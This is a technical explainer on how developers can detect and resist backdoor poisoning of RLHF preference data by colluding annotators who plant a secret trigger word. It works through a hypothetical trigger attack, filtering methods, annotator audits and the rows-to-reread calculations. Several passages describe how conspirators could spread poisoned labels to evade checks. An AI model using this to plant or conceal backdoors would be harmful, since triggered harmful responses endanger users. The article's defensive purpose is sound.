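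Newer versions for language models look at gradients, the changes to the weights that training on each row would make. *GradSentry* (2026) calls clustering these gradients the best available method, and proposes scoring each row separately by how widely its gradient is spread over different directions. Both methods were designed for fine-tuning examples, where the attacker's output is written out in full, whereas the responses in a SUDO row are ordinary and only their ranking is wrong. *SAFER* (2025) is closer to that case because it uses sparse autoencoder features of a reward model to identify problematic preference labels.

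### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer could leave the poison in and use a loss that expects mistakes. A simple version assumes that any label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and so trains partly on the opposite choice:

$$L_\epsilon = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

where $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta r) = 1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the model aims for a lead of about 0.85 points and has no reason to go further. In the toy model, the false rows then pull $b-a$ towards 0.85 instead of pushing it up indefinitely. The harmful response's lead is smaller, but it still wins whenever the trigger is present, and the same is true for any $\epsilon$ below one half.

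*The Alignment Illusion* makes the same argument about its attack on image models. According to the paper, most robust training methods assume random noise, and regularisation shrinks the attacker's effect without changing its direction, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. Random mistakes largely cancel because they point in different directions, whereas the SUDO annotator's false labels all point the same way on the same word. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), which develops preference training for data with several kinds of noise, treats backdoors as a separate vulnerability.

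Pathmanathan and colleagues had more success with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This greatly weakened both fixed and varying triggers, and the developer doesn't need to find the poison to use it. But the researchers warn that adversarial training often makes a model perform worse and needs careful adjustment.

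### Retraining without the suspect rows

After a check flags suspect comparisons, the developer can remove them and retrain the model. Wang and colleagues tried this against their attack that made answers longer, dropping the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss. The retrained model's answers were shorter, but it also gave more harmful ones. Loss is high for any comparison the model fits poorly, and some of those removed were probably honest labels that taught it something about safety.

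If the attackers used a secret trigger, the filter's success would depend on when the developer measured the loss. Early in training, a model that does not yet respond to the trigger usually has a much higher loss on a false row than on an honest one. Once the model has learned the trigger, the two losses can be equal, and the filter would remove only honest rows. As with relabelling, the developer should measure the loss with a model that has not been trained on the rows being checked.

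Better detection doesn't always make the model proportionally safer. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested an audit of labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker changed only labels, and the audit scored each label by whether similar pictures had the same one. For one pair of classes, it ranked the false labels almost perfectly, and the attack's success fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. For three other pairs, the ranking was worse and varied in quality, but roughly a quarter of the attack survived in each case. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports more generally that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

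A developer who has found the trigger word can do better by correcting the labels on its rows than by deleting the rows. Each corrected row becomes an honest comparison that contains the trigger, which pushes $b$ down. Yeh and Li got poor results from flipping labels, but that may not apply here, because most of the labels they flipped may have been right, while second raters would reject 95% of the labels on these rows. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a similar repair on chat models that were already poisoned, by adding the known trigger to clean prompts and training the models further on honest preferences. This removed a fixed trigger far more easily than one that varied from prompt to prompt, where the developer had found only some of the variants.

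## What could checks on the annotators catch?

The false rows containing SUDO also all come from one annotator. If the developer recorded who made each comparison, it can group the rows by annotator and look for people whose choices second raters often reverse. This could work even when the trigger is an angry tone or a subject that no list of words would capture.

Employers have long monitored crowdworkers' work, but mostly to find careless or incompetent ones. Unlike a careless annotator, who makes mistakes throughout the data, the SUDO annotator mislabels only rows that contain his secret word.

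### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary tasks to test an annotator. Such questions are hard to find in preference data because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, people's preferences differ and no comparison comes with a true label. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, concluded that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and looks like a normal task. To find candidates, they picked the comparisons where a reward model was most confident. In most of the six public datasets they checked, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. They suggest a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

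Liu and colleagues tried this on 90 annotators from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. They compared their realistic gold questions with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one differed more in accuracy on the remaining tasks when the checks were gold questions.

This method assumes that annotators treat gold questions and ordinary tasks alike. In one of Liu and colleagues' models, an annotator chooses carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise flips a coin, and $\theta$ is the same for every task. The SUDO annotator's $\theta$ is 1 whenever the trigger is absent. The developer doesn't know the trigger and can't put it in a gold question, so the annotator answers every gold question honestly and passes. Adding more gold questions would only make the developer more confident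 that he is a good worker.

He doesn't even need to work out which questions are gold. Colluding workers can identify them, though, because there are few of them, as Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. Identifying them would be even easier in Anthropic's procedure, because workers wrote their own prompts and would notice one they hadn't written.

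### Rereading each person's own rows

The developer can instead have second raters reread a random sample of each annotator's own comparisons, which would include some with the trigger. Take the imaginary team of 70, with about 608 rows each, and assume as before that second raters reverse 30% of honest labels and 95% of poisoned ones. An annotator who has poisoned a fraction $f$ of his rows then has a disagreement rate of

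$$d = 0.30 + 0.65f$$

One person who placed all 212 poisoned rows would have poisoned 35% of his work, so his disagreement rate would be about 53%. The number of rows needed to tell him from an honest colleague is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.3\times 0.7} + 1.282\sqrt{d(1-d)}}{d-0.3}\right)^2$$

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of flagging an honest annotator to 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of flagging the attacker. For $d = 0.53$, the check needs about 38 rows. It would need about 100 if he had swapped labels on random rows, so that second raters reversed only 70% of the swaps.

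The difference $d - 0.3$ is squared in the denominator, so an attacker who halves the share of his rows that he poisons makes the developer reread about four times as many rows. Attackers working together can exploit this by splitting the poisoned rows among themselves, so that each poisons a smaller share.

| Poisoned rows in total | People sharing them | Poisoned share of each person's rows | Disagreement rate | Rows to reread per person |
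|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 1 | 35% | 53% | 38 |
| 212 | 2 | 17% | 41% | 150 |
| 212 | 3 | 12% | 38% | 330 |
| 212 | 5 | 7% | 35% | 900 |
| 2,127 | 4 | 87% | 87% | 7 |
| 2,127 | 10 | 35% | 53% | 38 |
| 2,127 | 50 | 7% | 35% | 900 |

The developer could not reliably expose five people sharing the 212 rows, because it would need to reread about 900 rows from each person and each has produced only 608. If it reread everything, it would have about a 79% chance of flagging each conspirator, and would also flag about three of the 65 honest annotators. But it would then have relabelled the whole dataset, and a test of each word would find the conspirators' phrase if they all used the same one.

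Spreading the work helps an attacker much less if he needs 2,127 rows to get his backdoor through PPO. Four people would each have to poison most of their work, and checking seven rows from each would be enough to expose them. The formula is too rough for such small samples, but by exact calculation, a rule that flags anyone with at least five reversals in seven rows would catch each conspirator 95% of the time and wrongly flag an honest annotator 3% of the time. To bring the conspirators' disagreement rates down to 35%, the attacker would need about 50 accomplices in a team of 70. So this check works better against the larger amount of poisoned data needed to backdoor the chat model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments than against the smaller amount that inverts a reward model.

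False alarms add to the work. Rereading 38 rows from each person would cover 2,660 rows, about 6% of the dataset, and would flag three or four honest people. The developer could then reread more of the flagged people's work before accusing anyone. Without this second check, it would need to reread about 86 rows from each person, or 14% of the dataset, to keep the risk of any false accusation across the team to 5%.

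A bigger problem is that honest annotators have different disagreement rates, while the formula sets them all at exactly 30%. If their rates ranged from 20% to 40%, a conspirator at 35% would look normal no matter how many of his rows the developer reread, though a lone attacker at 53% would still stand out. The busiest annotators could hide most easily. A contractor with a tenth of the data, like the top five on *WebGPT*, could place 212 false rows by poisoning 5% of his work. That would raise his disagreement rate to only 33%, and the developer would have to reread about 1,750 rows to detect it, even if all honest annotators had the same rate.

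A saboteur who knows the developer's threshold can also plan his sabotage so that he still passes. Liu and colleagues analysed a similar problem with bonuses. An annotator who knows how the developer decides on a bonus will put in just enough effort to earn it, so adding test questions reduces uncertainty about the outcome much more slowly than if his effort were fixed.

### When several people label the same row

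If several people label each comparison, the developer can estimate everyone's reliability without an answer key. The standard method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that he answers $k$ when the true answer is $t$. Neither the matrices nor the true answers are known, so the method alternates between them. Given some guess at the matrices, the probability that the true answer to comparison $i$ is $t$ is

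$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer, $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, and the product runs over the people who labelled that comparison. The method then treats these probabilities as the truth, counts how often each annotator gave each answer, and updates his matrix. It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. People who usually side with other reliable people end up with more influence.

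The model assumes that each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and that annotators' errors are independent given the true answer (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*). The SUDO annotator violates the first assumption, and a group of conspirators violates both.

An annotator who falsifies only a few labels can keep most of his influence. Suppose two honest raters are equally good and disagree 30% of the time. Each is then right about 82% of the time. With two possible answers, the model weights a rater who is right with probability $q$ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.49 for an honest rater. Someone who falsifies 35% of his labels is right only 53% of the time, and his vote counts for about 8% as much as an honest one. Someone who falsifies 7% keeps about 77% of an honest rater's weight. He gets that weight from his labels on ordinary rows, but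 it also applies to his false labels on the triggered ones.

Overlapping labels would still damage the attack, because honest people would judge the conspirators' prompts. Suppose each prompt's author and two randomly chosen colleagues label it, and the majority decides. With five conspirators among 70 people, at least one of the two colleagues would be another conspirator for about 11% of the triggered prompts. Honest mistakes would affect another 9%, so about one triggered prompt in five would get a false label. The rest would become honest comparisons that contain the trigger, which teach the reward model to ignore it. This scheme would require three times as much labelling.

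Traganitis and Giannakis propose a way to identify the conspirators by calculating how often each pair of annotators agrees. If the honest annotators follow Dawid and Skene's model, their agreement rates form a pattern that a few numbers per person can describe. The method sorts people into two groups according to how well they fit such a pattern. To decide which group is honest, the developer must either know one trustworthy annotator or assume that most annotators are honest. But the SUDO conspirators would agree suspiciously often only on triggered prompts, so an agreement rate averaged over all the rows they share would hardly change.

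Too much agreement doesn't prove collusion either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' mood and attention can affect their choices, and that these effects may be correlated across annotators. A tiring batch of violent conversations might lead several honest annotators to make the same mistakes.

Results for other kinds of crowdsourced labels depend heavily on how clever the adversaries are. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a crowd in which up to 40 saboteurs joined 45 honest workers. Two probabilistic methods of combining answers stayed accurate until about 35% of the crowd was malicious, although their results became more erratic. A vote weighted by reliability did worse than a simple majority vote once saboteurs made up about 30% of the crowd. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), Fang, Sun and colleagues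 let the attackers tailor their answers to the aggregation method, and 10% malicious workers were enough to distort numerical ratings badly.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference data to clean up honest disagreement in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimated annotators' reliability from two datasets, gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed, and trained two models with DPO and two related methods. With DPO on MultiPref, one of the datasets, Llama-3-8B's win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of that gain disappeared when they left out the reliability estimates. The experiments tested how well the method handles ordinary inconsistency and did not measure how often it detects saboteurs.

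Reliability scores from two datasets show how much honest annotators vary. Most of MultiPref's 227 annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second dataset's six scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. A score is the average of the diagonal probabilities in a person's confusion matrix, so it isn't directly comparable with a disagreement rate. But with a spread this wide, a shift of five points would probably go unnoticed. The lowest MultiPref scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would therefore lose many occasional workers and might keep the malicious annotators.

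Removing annotators also changes what the model learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If an annotator scores low, it is better to reread their rows than to delete them.

### Separating the roles

Having different people write the prompts and rank the responses, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, would make it harder for any annotator to poison the data in the first place. In the toy reward model, the trigger reverses the ranking only if more than half of the labels on triggered prompts are false. Suppose that $k$ of the 70 annotators are conspirators, that the developer picks the second person at random, and that honest people mislabel 5% of triggered rows. The false share is then

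$$\frac{k-1}{69} + 0.05\left(1-\frac{k-1}{69}\right)$$

which first exceeds one half when $k$ is 34. The attacker would have to recruit nearly half the team, even for the 212 rows that a single person could otherwise supply.

This protection depends on the developer assigning the tasks. If workers could browse the prompts and choose which to rank, conspirators could look for each other's phrase. The protection also doesn't cover annotators who can edit responses.

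The roles can be separated without interrupting live conversations. The person chatting with the model could still pick the reply that continues the conversation, while the developer trains only on the other person's ranking. The developer would also have two opinions on every row, and could calculate each author's disagreement rate from all 608 of his rows.

### Limiting each person's share

The developer can also cap each annotator's share of the comparisons. If the cap is $c$, $k$ conspirators can poison at most $kc$ of the data. With a cap of 0.5%, poisoning 5% of the data takes at least ten people, each falsifying every comparison they supply. The cap also makes rereading more effective, because poisoned rows make up a larger share of each conspirator's work. Five people sharing 212 poisoned rows would have about 213 rows each and would have to poison 20% of them. Their disagreement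 rates would rise from 35% to 43%, and the developer could expose each of them by rereading about 115 rows instead of an impossible 900.

But a 0.5% cap requires at least 200 annotators, most of whom would have less practice than the small group of trusted workers that Anthropic preferred in 2022. The cap also applies to each account, so the developer must make sure that nobody has more than one.

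Another option is to change how training combines people's preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method that, without relying on payments, is robust to annotators who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own views. The method addresses disagreement over the model's general behaviour, which is a different problem from a secret trigger.

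### Keeping a record of who did what

All these checks on individuals require an identifier on each row, which can be a random code rather than a name. Public datasets often lack one. Rando and Tramèr mention none when they describe Anthropic's harmlessness data. Huang and colleagues used two datasets, MultiPref, which has identifiers for its 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2, which has none. For HelpSteer2, they treated each annotation's position in the list as if it were a person. This captured some real differences in how people scored answers, but it would be a poor security check, because one person's labels could be spread over several positions and mixed with other people's.

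The original developer may have kept annotator identifiers that are missing from the public version, but anyone who downloads the data can check only the rows and words, not the annotators. Identifiers would also help after an attack. If somebody discovered a trigger in a released model, the developer could find out who wrote it and recheck everything else those people contributed, including rows with other triggers.

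### Checks in practice

Liu and colleagues say that annotation currently relies on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, and complained that people had "tried to cheat and scam the system" before being removed. This one anonymous report suggests that the platform catches some people who want money for bad work, but a saboteur would take care to do good work on everything except the rows that contain his trigger.

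Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe a stricter system. They hired annotators through a local company instead of Mechanical Turk or Upwork, partly to sign legal agreements and meet face to face. About 200 candidates took a test, and the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers were hired. The company's quality team reviewed every batch of work. The researchers then reread at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to approve any rejection.

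The entrance test has the same weakness as gold questions, since a saboteur would answer it honestly. The rereading is more useful. Suppose the researchers check ten rows from a batch of 100, and agree with 90% of honest labels and 5% of poisoned ones. They would accept 74% of an honest annotator's batches but only about 5% of batches in which 35% of the rows were poisoned. If only 7% were poisoned, as with the five conspirators, they would accept about half.

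Adding up each person's results over many batches would make the check more powerful, as would higher agreement between raters. If second raters reverse 10% of honest labels instead of 30%, exposing one of the five conspirators takes about 260 rows instead of 900, and he has produced 608. The clear instructions and careful training that Dai and colleagues introduced to improve quality would therefore also make sabotage easier to detect. Their annotators, like those for *BeaverTails*, did not write the prompts, so they had little chance to plant a secret phrase.
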